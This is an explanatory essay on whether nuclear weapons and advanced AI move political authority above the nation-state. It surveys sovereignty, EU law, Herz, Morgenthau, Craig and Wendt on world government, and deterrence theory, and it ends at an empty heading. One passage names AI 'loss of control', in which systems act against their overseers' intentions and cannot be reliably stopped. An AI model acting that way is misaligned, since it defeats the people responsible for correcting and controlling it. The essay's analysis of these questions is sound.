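# Do nuclear weapons and advanced AI push government beyond the nation-state?

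## What it means for authority to move above the state

Since 1945 scientists, diplomats and political theorists have argued over whether some technologies are too dangerous for separate national governments to manage. The argument began with nuclear weapons, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up much of it. Proposals range from regular talks between governments, to an international body that would own the dangerous material, to a world state with the global equivalent of a national government's monopoly on legitimate force. Sceptics answer that states adapt by threatening retaliation or binding one another through treaties, and so stay in charge. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a state losing authority.

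### Sovereignty and the bodies above it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty at its core as supreme authority within a territory. A sovereign state has a recognised right to that authority and is subject to no higher authority it has not accepted. Authority here means an acknowledged right to command, which is more than the power to make people obey. A government that cannot stop smugglers has lost some control of its border, but it is still the only body entitled to write the customs law. The entry dates the consolidation of a system of sovereign states to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, though many scholars now dispute this dating.

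The political scientist Stephen Krasner blurred the line between authority and control when he counted control over what crosses a border (goods, money, people, disease) as one of four kinds of sovereignty. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, accepts most of Krasner's typology but does not count border control as sovereignty, because it is a matter of power and not of constitutional right. Philpott's usage suits the study of weapons better, because a missile that no defence can stop takes away a government's control over what happens to its cities without changing its legal authority.

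States have built two kinds of organisation above themselves. In one kind, the intergovernmental body, they cooperate but each keeps the right to refuse. The military alliance NATO is an example. According to NATO (2023), its members do not vote. At every level, from the top council to the smallest committee, they consult until they reach a decision acceptable to everyone. NATO has worked this way since 1949.

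A supranational body can bind a member without that member's consent to each decision. On 26 January 2026 ministers of the European Union (EU) approved a law ending imports of Russian gas by late 2027. Hungary and Slovakia, both heavily dependent on Russian energy, voted against it and Bulgaria abstained, but the law still binds them. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 3.5 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU countries give final approval to Russian gas ban* (2026). Hungary and Slovakia challenged the law in the EU's own court, and both cases were still pending in November, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026).

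The two governments had consented earlier to a general procedure, without knowing every decision it would produce. According to *The ABC of EU Law*, the official guide from the Publications Office of the European Union, EU members "have ceded some of their sovereign rights" and given the Union powers to act independently. Members can also withdraw their consent, as the United Kingdom did when it left on 31 January 2020 after 47 years of membership.

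The gas law also shows that such bodies mix intergovernmental and supranational decision-making. Sanctions on Russian gas would have needed the agreement of all 27 members, so the EU never proposed them and passed a law by reinforced majority instead. The University of Portsmouth's *Sovereignty intergovernmentalism and supranationalism* (2013) treats the two types as ends of a continuum and finds no EU structure that is purely one or the other. It therefore makes more sense to ask who decides on a particular matter than whether a whole state is sovereign. EU members have handed over much of their trade policy, and many have also handed over their currency, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they remain sovereign in defence, which includes nuclear weapons.

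### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for moving authority upward often has three steps, any of which can fail: a state can no longer protect its people alone, this creates pressure for shared control, and authority then moves to a body above the state.

By the end of the 1950s, France had lost the ability to protect its people from a Soviet nuclear attack, and it moved away from shared control. It built its own bomb, first tested in February 1960, for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In 1966, under President Charles de Gaulle, it pulled its forces out of NATO's integrated command. De Gaulle doubted that an ally would risk its own cities for French ones, so France's vulnerability gave him a reason to share less control.

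Pressure for shared control can also build up without result. In the standard case, the United States proposed in 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international owner, but no authority moved above the state. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, reports Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive.

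Authority sometimes shifts without weapons being involved. Philpott borrows Krasner's example of a government that accepts International Monetary Fund loan conditions and so compromises its freedom from outside interference in its domestic affairs. Europe's single currency is a larger example. A transfer of authority during the nuclear age therefore does not prove that nuclear weapons caused it.

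All three links have held together at least once. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and their neighbours, on which armies then depended. He hoped to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", as a guide from the Publications Office of the European Union puts it. Six states signed the treaty on 18 April 1951 and placed both industries under a joint authority with its own permanent officials. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to control a technology through its physical inputs, but a narrow one, because rivals at full strength have much less reason to agree than these states did. The six were on the same side of the Cold War, and according to the same guide, it took "the complete collapse of Europe" to make a new order possible.

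### Five levels of shared authority

Krasner argued more broadly that states have always violated one another's sovereignty and bargained away their own, so there was never an intact system for modern technology to erode. Philpott accepts his evidence but objects that he gives no way to judge how serious any one compromise is. A scale of five levels gives a rough way to do so for nuclear weapons and AI.

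| Level | What the state agrees to | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation | Discussing its plans and worries with other governments | Some time and some secrecy | Every decision |
| 2. Promises each side checks by its own means | A limit on what it builds or does, while others watch from outside | The freedom to exceed the limit | Closed territory |
| 3. International inspection | Visits by outside officials to agreed sites | The right to shut those officials out | Ownership of what they inspect, and the final say over its own conduct |
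| 4. Binding decisions | Rulings of a common body, including those it opposed | The right to refuse case by case | Its own police and army, and in some bodies the right to leave |
| 5. International ownership or monopoly of force | A common body that owns the dangerous material or holds the only lawful arms | Its own title to the material, or its own forces | Powers in other fields |

NATO's Article 4 lets a member bring any issue to the others' attention for consultation. NATO says such a request can be an invitation to members to give up some of their national discretion to the group, but they are not obliged to accept.

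The next two levels differ in verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The Soviet–American missile limits of 1972 relied on national technical means, each side's own satellites and sensors, which it could use without permission to enter the other's territory. Inspection is more intrusive; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and visits, to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. An inspector who finds something wrong can report it but cannot order the government to stop. On a strict reading, then, authority moves above the state only when an outside body can make decisions that bind it.

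The levels rank arrangements by who decides, not by how much danger they remove. A treaty that rival states monitor by satellite may scrap thousands of missiles and still rank below a binding ruling on a trivial matter.

Binding decisions need not bind everyone equally. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders to all member states, but each of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto any such order. For those five, the Council is in effect an intergovernmental body.

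A state can keep most of its powers over nuclear material even when an international body owns it. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six states founded by treaty in 1957, legally owns the "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, within its safeguards system. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) establishes this ownership, but Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, safety rules and the supply agency's option to buy. The holder also bears any gain or loss in the material's value. Material for defence is exempt from the safeguards and so from common ownership. Euratom is therefore formally at the top of the scale, but its members still decide how to use the fuel. France and West Germany had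 quarrelled for months over how far ownership should reach, and according to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, it took a meeting of heads of government in February 1957 to limit it to the special materials.

### Weapons and the size of states

The idea that weapons help to set the scale of government is older than the atomic bomb. Its best-known version comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Military historians have added the role of gunpowder. Cannon could break the walls that had let local lords defy their kings. Fortresses able to resist cannon, and the larger armies needed to besiege them, cost more than a lord or a small town could raise. Rulers who wanted to survive kept troops on permanent pay, which required regular taxes and officials to assess and collect them. The officials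 stayed on after the wars ended. Neighbours absorbed many of the units that could not keep up. Tilly estimated that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent polities in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900.

If costlier and more destructive weapons favoured larger political units, nuclear weapons might be expected to favour one larger than the nation-state. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued that nuclear weapons had already destroyed the protection that territory once gave.

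The main objection to Tilly comes from another political scientist, Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). Spruyt argues that war rewards whoever can raise money and soldiers, and that sovereign territorial states were not the only organisations that could do so. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns with no common sovereign, beat the king of Denmark and dictated terms to him in 1370. But the League had no single authority that could standardise law, coinage and weights across a territory and make promises that bound everyone in it. Rulers who had such authority preferred to deal with others like themselves. The timing gives Spruyt's argument some support. The historian Joseph Strayer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thought that Britain and France looked much like sovereign states by about 1300, before gunpowder had changed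 European warfare.

Tilly's defenders can reply that most of the five hundred polities disappeared later, when gunpowder armies were most expensive. That seems right, and it preserves the claim that military costs reduced the number of small polities, but not the stronger claim that a weapon determines the form of government that follows. The pattern is also hard to extend past 1945, because early modern states grew largely by annexing their neighbours, and a nuclear-armed neighbour is very hard to annex.

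### Why writers compare nuclear weapons with AI

Most of the evidence on whether a dangerous technology moves authority above the state comes from nuclear history. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. It presented its plan for international control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Six European states signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957, and the IAEA was established on 29 July that year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026.

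Hatz finds that writers usually compare AI with nuclear technology because of the size of the possible harm. Nuclear technology is the nearest historical example of a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the harm might come from deliberate misuse or from loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot be reliably stopped. Both technologies also have civilian uses that governments want to keep, so a simple ban is unattractive. And both depend on a physical input that somebody might count and restrict. For a bomb this is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, while for advanced AI the most likely candidate is the computer chip.

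An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs vast quantities of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. This takes thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. The chips' processing power is called compute. Engineers measure the compute used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Chip supply is concentrated in a few countries: American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025).

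The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has well-known weaknesses. AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and no event has produced a shared view of AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, since it also helps to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The reply is fair, but the review selected works that already draw on nuclear history, so it cannot show that aviation or finance would be less useful precedents.

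Chips are less like uranium than they first appear. They give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find. The finished products also differ, because once a developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run it and the developer cannot recall it. Controlling chips may limit who trains the next such model, but it does much less to restrict copies already in circulation.

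## The argument that states can no longer protect their people

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons undermine the state comes from John Herz, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany who became a prominent realist in the United States. Realists explain world politics mainly by states' competition for power and security. Herz based his theory of the state on the idea that, in the long run, people accept the authority of whoever can protect them. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) called the nation-state "the basic protective unit" and thought that its meaning and function had become doubtful.

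### The hard shell

Herz began with how gunpowder changed whom people obeyed. Once it had defeated the castle, people who had sheltered behind a local lord's walls needed a ruler who could defend a wider area at its frontier. Inside the frontier, the ruler put down private armies and people could live in relative peace. Herz called this defended frontier the state's "hard shell". He thought that a government's legal claim to jurisdiction rested on its physical ability to defend the frontier (Stirk, 2005, *John H. Herz*).

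Herz found an early version of the idea in the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in the seventeenth century about princes' right to send ambassadors. Leibniz's test of sovereignty was whether anyone else could station troops in a prince's lands. A sovereign could compel his subjects, and nobody could compel him except by going to war. His territory also had to be large enough to defend. Herz noted that the League of Nations still applied a similar rule after the First World War, when it rejected Liechtenstein's application.

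By then, a state's borders were already giving its people less protection. A naval blockade could starve an industrial country of food and raw materials without a soldier crossing its border. Propaganda could win supporters for a foreign power inside the country, and bombers could fly over its army to reach its cities. Benjamin Franklin had foreseen attack from the air in 1783, when he watched a balloon ascent in Paris and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard against ten thousand men "descending from the clouds".

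In Stirk's summary of Herz, nuclear weapons bypassed the shell altogether. A government can ration food, censor newspapers and shoot down so many bombers that the enemy cannot sustain its air raids. Shooting down the same share would not protect people from a nuclear attack, because a single bomber that gets through can destroy a city. If people obey the state because it protects them, it loses the basis of its authority when it can no longer do so.

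Herz did not think deterrence could replace the protection that defensible borders had given states. Each side would have to act on its guess about what the other side thought it intended, and he saw no end to this guessing.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a state that cannot protect its people will lose their obedience. German armies overran Belgium in 1914 and again in 1940, and both times Belgians went back to the state that had failed to protect them. Liechtenstein has no army, yet it joined the United Nations in 1990. These cases fit better with the view that sovereignty is a recognised right, which can outlast the power to defend it. Herz's defenders could answer that Belgium changed course after 1945 by joining NATO and the European Coal and Steel Community. That is fair, but Belgium made those choices before any rival could reach it with a large nuclear force.

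### Herz's retraction

Eleven years later, Herz (1968) withdrew his prediction in *The Territorial State Revisited*. The introduction to the article in the journal *Polity* praised him for admitting a mistake in print, but added that some readers might think he had been right the first time.

According to Stirk, Herz now considered the earlier article somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality". One reason was that intercontinental missiles, which could be fired from home soil, made foreign bases less important to the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s both kept troops and bases on their allies' territory, which by Leibniz's test made those allies less than fully sovereign. Herz also gave weight to nationalism, because people who regard a state as their own will resist foreign control even if its borders cannot keep missiles out. He also thought that the nuclear powers'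 fear of using their weapons left other states more room to act.

He was not confident about any of this. He called many newly independent former colonies "synthetic and nonviable units", and feared that it was almost too late for the new territoriality to develop. If the territorial state did fail, he now foresaw "genuine, raw chaos" rather than the higher authority he had once expected to replace it.

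Herz retracted his prediction that people would stop obeying states that could not protect them, but the retraction leaves his argument about security almost untouched. Missiles freed allies from hosting foreign bases, but they could also reach those allies' cities in about half an hour, so the people there were no safer than in 1957. The record since then supports the retraction. Nuclear-armed states have been open to destruction for decades, and their citizens still pay taxes to them and accept their laws.

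*The territorial trap*, a critique of international relations theory, traces the debate to Herz's 1957 article and objects that the participants asked only whether the territorial state was present or absent. The objection applies to both of Herz's articles. A state can lose the ability to keep out missiles but keep its authority over almost everything else, and neither "demise" nor "new territoriality" describes such a state well.

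### Morgenthau and Craig on a monopoly of force

Herz stopped short of calling for a world state. He hoped that governments would recognise a common interest in survival, and Stirk notes that any rescue still had to come through nation-states. Hans Morgenthau, another refugee from Germany and the leading American realist of the period, went further. In 1947 he had described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster", but hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles changed his mind. Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that by the early 1960s Morgenthau was writing that the danger of nuclear war pointed towards merging all national sovereignties into one state with a monopoly of the most destructive weapons.

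Morgenthau reached this view by thinking about disarmament. In 1957 he told a US Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament would amount to setting up a world government. Every state knew that any other could hide a few bombs, so none would disarm completely without an authority able to check and coerce all the others. But the United States and the Soviet Union would not create a power greater than themselves while they were competing. Morgenthau argued in the 1960 edition of his textbook *Politics Among Nations* that they armed because they were rivals, so they would have to settle the rivalry before they could disarm.

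Morgenthau rejected two shortcuts. One was for the United States to disarm alone, which would leave the Soviet Union unopposed. The other was for the West to conquer the Soviet Union and impose a world state by force. He recommended negotiation and arms control in the meantime, and during the 1960s he turned most of his attention to opposing the Vietnam War.

Campbell Craig, a scholar of international politics at Cardiff University, has revived Morgenthau's conclusion. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig (2008) accepts that deterrence prevented nuclear war between the superpowers, but part of his case is that it would have to keep working for as long as states have the weapons. A warning system might fail, a leader might panic, or a third country might provoke an attack. Even small risks add up over time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, a figure chosen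 only for illustration, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent.

The rest of the argument is that states cannot trust each other to disarm. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide, and a few are enough to decide a war, so a government that disarms while its rival keeps a handful puts itself at the rival's mercy. In 1946, when the United States was considering international control of atomic energy, its Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. Craig concludes that states will give up their weapons only to an authority that also takes everyone else's and can stop anyone from building more. He calls such an authority "Weberian", after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. It could be fairly weak in other respects.

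Craig doubts, for the same reason, that stronger international agencies would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls this looser arrangement global governance, which differs from world government in lacking centralised, coercive power. Craig notes in a 2008 essay that the European Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from taking part in the Iraq War. If an agency is unable to keep its members out of a war, it cannot guarantee that they will never use nuclear weapons.

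Craig explains well why states refuse half-measures, but he is less convincing on how a world state would provide the certainty they want. Its inspectors would have to find hidden bombs just as a treaty's inspectors would, and a state that had kept one could threaten to use it if the world authority tried to punish the cheating. The monopoly reassures everyone only once it is complete, and governments have to hand over their weapons before then. Cheating might become harder after a world state had controlled every reactor and enrichment plant for a generation, but the first few years would still require a level of trust that Craig says states do not have.

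Craig's political conditions are also hard to meet. Russia and China would never submit to a body that the United States controlled, so he insists that the great powers would have to reach a real compromise before a nuclear war, because afterward it would be too late for the few survivors. In 2008 he believed that American predominance and the end of the Cold War had greatly improved the chances, but he warned that these circumstances would not last, and the expiry of New START is one sign that they have not.

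### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In Craig's view, a world state depends on a deliberate bargain. But Alexander Wendt, an American theorist of international relations, argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that the present system will eventually produce one even if nobody sets out to build it. He identifies two forces behind the process. The first is the struggle of people and groups for recognition, meaning that they want others to treat them as having a standing of their own instead of as objects to use or destroy. The second is anarchy, which in this field means only that states have no common ruler. Anarchy leads states to fear one another and develop ever more destructive weapons, which make it more dangerous to deny others recognition.

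Wendt's process has five stages, and the faults of each one push states towards the next.

1. **A system of states.** States accept no limits on what they may do to one another, and each may try to conquer or destroy its neighbours. Wendt associates this stage with Thomas Hobbes. Permanent insecurity is exhausting, and states that cannot eliminate their rivals gradually come to accept their existence.
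2. **A society of states.** States now recognise one another's sovereignty, but they still regard limited war as an acceptable way to settle a dispute. Wendt associates this stage with John Locke. War becomes harder to tolerate as weapons improve, especially for the people whom governments send to fight.
3. **World society.** States expect to settle their disputes peacefully and stop regarding one another as physical threats. They have no common defence, however, if one of them breaks the peace.
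4. **Collective security.** All members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But each remains sovereign and can decide not to help, and a great power can turn on the others.
5. **A world state.** A common authority makes binding decisions about the use of force and can enforce them against any member.

The last step matters most for the nuclear argument. Wendt thinks any arrangement short of a world state will remain unstable because of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". Other states can combine their strength against a small aggressor, but a large nuclear power can still refuse to obey them.

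Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and it would need neither a single leader nor a single army. National armies could carry out its decisions under contract, perhaps as NATO's members do. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would be a world state. Such a state is easier to imagine than Craig's but less reassuring, because a national army that holds nuclear weapons for the common authority can still refuse its orders.

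As evidence, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 when Wendt wrote. In the nuclear age, however, the number has so far risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent. Wendt acknowledges this increase, which does not refute a theory about the very long run. But the long-run fall from many units to a few does not show that the number will eventually reach one.

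*Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, by Vaughn Shannon, disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt had made his name as a constructivist, a theorist who holds that shared ideas shape how states behave and that people can change those ideas. Shannon replied that on this view a world state is possible, but history can also move backwards. Wendt does not ignore human choice, since he allows for temporary setbacks and many routes to the same result. But his own comparison supports Shannon. Wendt writes that an embryo will become an adult unless disease or death interrupts its development, and a large nuclear war could interrupt the development of a world state in the same way. His theory may describe where states are heading if they survive, but it does not show that they will survive. Wendt guesses that a world state will appear within 100 to 200 years. At the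 illustrative risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 200 years is about 87 per cent.

### Tyranny with nowhere to flee

Immanuel Kant set out the classic objection to a world state in the eighteenth century. Under a world state, a tyrant's subjects could not escape abroad, and there would be no foreign governments to shelter them, help them rebel or defeat the tyrant in war. Kant also thought that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a world despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states.

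Craig's 2008 essay gives two replies to Kant. The first is that Kant was comparing world government with eighteenth-century war, which could not destroy humanity, and nuclear weapons have since made war far more dangerous. The second, from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, is that governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxation and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to use in this way.

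The argument from nuclear danger has some force, but it is incomplete because risk would also accumulate under a world state. Its safeguards against dictatorship would have to work every year, just as deterrence does now. A nuclear war might kill most of humanity, while a tyranny might last for centuries, and comparing them depends partly on values.

Even without foreign enemies, a world state could cite internal threats to justify repression, as dictators have done with supposed traitors and saboteurs. The threat would be genuine, since anyone with a hidden stock of plutonium could endanger the state. Craig himself makes a similar point in his later criticism of Deudney, arguing that a body charged with preventing secret rearmament could hardly avoid acquiring substantial powers. He calls the fear of tyranny "perfectly justifiable" but says it is better to look for ways to prevent tyranny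 than to rely on a weaker body that cannot do the job. Constitutional courts, divided powers and limits on the world authority's remit might help, but none would restore the outside refuge that concerned Kant.

### A government without a community

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, an influential realist, disagreed with advocates of world government. He argued in 1949 that people cannot create a community by setting up a government for it. A government depends on loyalties and habits that already exist, including enough mutual trust for the losers of a vote to accept the result. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers, but they cannot hold together a population that mostly rejects the government's authority. Niebuhr also doubted that fear of nuclear war would create the missing loyalty. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community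 because they feared one another.

Niebuhr's later views make the objection harder to dismiss. According to Craig's 2008 essay, by about 1960 Niebuhr agreed with Morgenthau that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to bring one about. The two positions are compatible because a world state could be necessary for safety and still be unattainable.

Craig answers that warring groups with different beliefs have often ended up under one government, and that seventy years earlier almost nobody would have predicted a union that included France and Germany. But these groups united under conditions that a world state would lack. Many states grew by conquest, which nuclear weapons have made close to suicidal between great powers. The six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community had a common Cold War rival, while a world state would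 have no outside rival to unite it. Even in Europe, governments have kept control of their own defence.

Wendt has a better reply, because he expects the community to form along the way rather than exist in advance. States first accept one another's existence, then give up war, then defend one another. By the last stage, people would think of humanity as a "We" while keeping their national identities. This is plausible over a century or two, but it helps Craig less, because his case rests on urgency. Waiting for a community to form would leave people living with the nuclear danger in the meantime. Creating a world state before then would require relying more heavily on force, which makes Kant's fear more realistic.

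### Secession and nuclear civil war

A world state could also break apart. The political scientist Luis Cabrera has warned that one built quickly to prevent nuclear war might provoke secession movements, and that the resulting conflicts could endanger people who had been relatively safe. If the seceding region held nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear civil war would replace the risk of nuclear war between states. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation* (Pavković 2015) examines four ways advocates of a global authority might respond.

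The gentlest option is to let members leave. James Yunker proposes a federal union whose members would have a right to secede and would keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Members could leave without fighting, but the union would not remove any weapons, and people would still depend on their own states for protection. Jonathan Schell would abolish nuclear weapons but let every state keep an inspected capacity to rebuild them at short notice. A state that broke the agreement would gain little, since others would quickly rearm. Pavković raises the difficult case of a country that is losing a conventional war, expects an occupation, and might build and use nuclear weapons anyway. He thinks Israel could conceivably face this choice.

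The other responses rely on force. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposes a Global Safety Authority that would put the right to live above national sovereignty and could kill people to destroy a state's nuclear weapons. For practical reasons he exempts the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals. Putting the right to live above sovereignty may justify stopping a secession, but it does not prevent the seceding state from firing back. Wendt would treat secession as a crime, which the world state's own forces or national armies under contract could suppress. He concedes that enforcement alone brings only temporary security and expects a shared identity to remove most of the motive to secede. Pavković objects that people with a common identity could still divide over other deep beliefs, and that a group under attack will defend itself whether or not it is considered criminal.

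Craig's monopoly of force is a partial answer that Pavković does not consider. If the central authority held every nuclear weapon, a breakaway region would start with none, and the war might be terrible without being nuclear on both sides. The danger would then be disloyalty among the officers guarding the arsenal. The nearest precedent is the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. By the end of 1996 the other three had sent all their warheads to Russia without a fight. This shows that a nuclear-armed state can break up peacefully, but the three governments gave up the weapons in return for American money and assurances from outside powers. If a world state broke up, there would be no outside power to offer either.

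## The argument that deterrence preserves the state

Deterrence theorists accept Herz's premise that no government can reliably keep nuclear weapons off its cities, but they think a state can survive this. A government that cannot stop an attack can still threaten to destroy the attacker's cities in return. If its enemies believe the threat, they will expect to lose more than they would gain by conquering the state, and the government will have protected its people without giving any authority to a body above it.

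### Retaliation in place of defence

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought it favoured aggressors. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, considered surprise and terror part of the weapon's nature. The American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that the bomb favoured aggressors only if they had no retaliation to fear. A government that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying its enemy's a few hours earlier. An attacker would hold back even if it only believed there was a good chance of retaliation. Brodie thought that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had mainly been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

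Brodie was impatient with campaigners for world government, who in his view stressed the danger so heavily that they never asked whether their plans were feasible. He did not object in principle to an international force that would retaliate on everyone's behalf. But a country could strengthen its own forces without the agreement of other governments, which an international scheme required.

Kenneth Waltz, an American realist, developed the argument most fully. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) distinguishes defence from deterrence. A state defends itself by making an attack hard to carry out, as France tried to do with the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany. It deters an attack by making it ruinous for the attacker, even if the attack is easy to carry out. In earlier wars, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's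 people. With nuclear missiles, even the side losing on the battlefield can destroy the winner's cities.

Waltz thought nuclear deterrence made land less important to a country's security. A country that relies on its army needs room to retreat and may seize a neighbour's territory as a buffer, but extra land doesn't make a country safer if it relies on nuclear retaliation. If he was right, nuclear weapons partly reverse the advantage that gunpowder gave to large states, because a small country with a few hidden missiles can also be too dangerous to conquer.

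In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Jervis explained why the nuclear threat works even on governments willing to accept heavy losses. Britain suffered badly in the Second World War but was still better off than it would have been if Germany had won. Jervis saw no such justification for an all-out nuclear war, since both sides would lose almost everything. The destruction might also take only hours, so a losing government might not have time to ask for terms before its losses became unbearable, as it usually can in a conventional war.

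The threat of nuclear retaliation does not protect everything a state claims. Waltz expected it to work for territory that is unmistakably a country's own, but not for disputed land, and he doubted that anyone would believe Israel would risk destruction to keep the territories it had occupied. Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. Kursk is harder to reconcile with Waltz's view, because the region is undisputedly Russian, yet Ukraine occupied part of it in August 2024 and held some of it for months without a nuclear response. Still, nobody has yet conquered a nuclear-armed state, so deterrence seems to protect a state's survival more reliably than its borders.

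### How much of a force has to survive

A threat to retaliate does not deter an enemy that can destroy all the weapons first. The state therefore needs a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to hit back. Suppose a country has ten warheads in separate hiding places and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, which leaves about a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives.

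| Warheads before the attack | Chance that at least one survives if the attacker destroys each with 90% probability | The same, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Waltz points out that in 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. One warhead could destroy the centre of a large city, so few political aims would justify the risk from even the remaining 10 per cent. He suggests that a small nuclear power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that more than ten were real.

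The superpowers had far more warheads than they needed for deterrence. In 1978 the United States had about 9,850 strategic warheads, with 2,150 on land, 5,120 at sea and 2,580 on bombers. One study Waltz cites estimated that about 6,400 would survive the best attack the Soviet Union could make in the mid-1980s, even if American forces were only on ordinary daily alert. About 1,000 warheads from some six submarines could destroy roughly three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets. China's force in the late 1970s was much weaker, with perhaps 120 to 160 unreliable missiles and 80 obsolete bombers. The Soviet Union probably knew where almost all of them were, but Waltz thought the force still deterred an attack because Soviet leaders could not be sure they had found every missile.

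These calculations assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. But a spy or a new kind of sensor might reveal every hiding place at once, and then a large force could fail as completely as a small one. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) warns that emerging technologies could change military competition in destabilising ways.

A government might also decide not to carry out its threat once its cities are in ruins, since retaliation cannot bring them back and may provoke another strike. Waltz answers that the attacker has to consider whether the victim would retaliate, and cannot safely count on it staying calm and calculating. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat "that leaves something to chance".

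### Security without a common authority

Deterrence requires much less trust than disarmament. In Craig's account, states refuse to disarm because a rival might hide a few bombs, but a few hidden bombs give a rival little advantage over a country that already has a secure second-strike force. Waltz thought that beyond a certain point neither side had to match the other's arms increases. Each government can protect itself as long as its enemies fear destruction, so no inspector or world authority has to guarantee those enemies' honesty.

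Nuclear weapons may make it harder to pool authority. Waltz agreed with de Gaulle that only a national authority could decide to use them, because the decision could amount to national suicide. He doubted that the states of Western Europe could build a joint force without merging completely. If any one government could veto the others' use of the weapons, an enemy might doubt that they would ever be used, but without a veto, each government would be trusting its neighbours with its survival.

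But nuclear weapons give a state only limited independence. Britain shared some of de Gaulle's doubts about the American guarantee, yet both Britain and France continued to rely on the United States for much of their defence after they had their own bombs. Waltz concluded that nuclear forces reduce a weaker state's dependence without ending it. Countries without nuclear weapons have to rely on alliances, their own armies or their neighbours' restraint. Jervis notes that nuclear-armed friends did not save Cambodia from conquest by Vietnam or Vietnam from an attack by China. The theory therefore explains the security of the few nuclear-armed states better than it explains the survival of the world's nearly two hundred states.

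In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney objects to calling deterrence a "nuclear revolution". He classes it as a moderate reform because it changed what armies were for but left states in charge, with no ruler above them.

### Waltz on the slow spread of nuclear weapons

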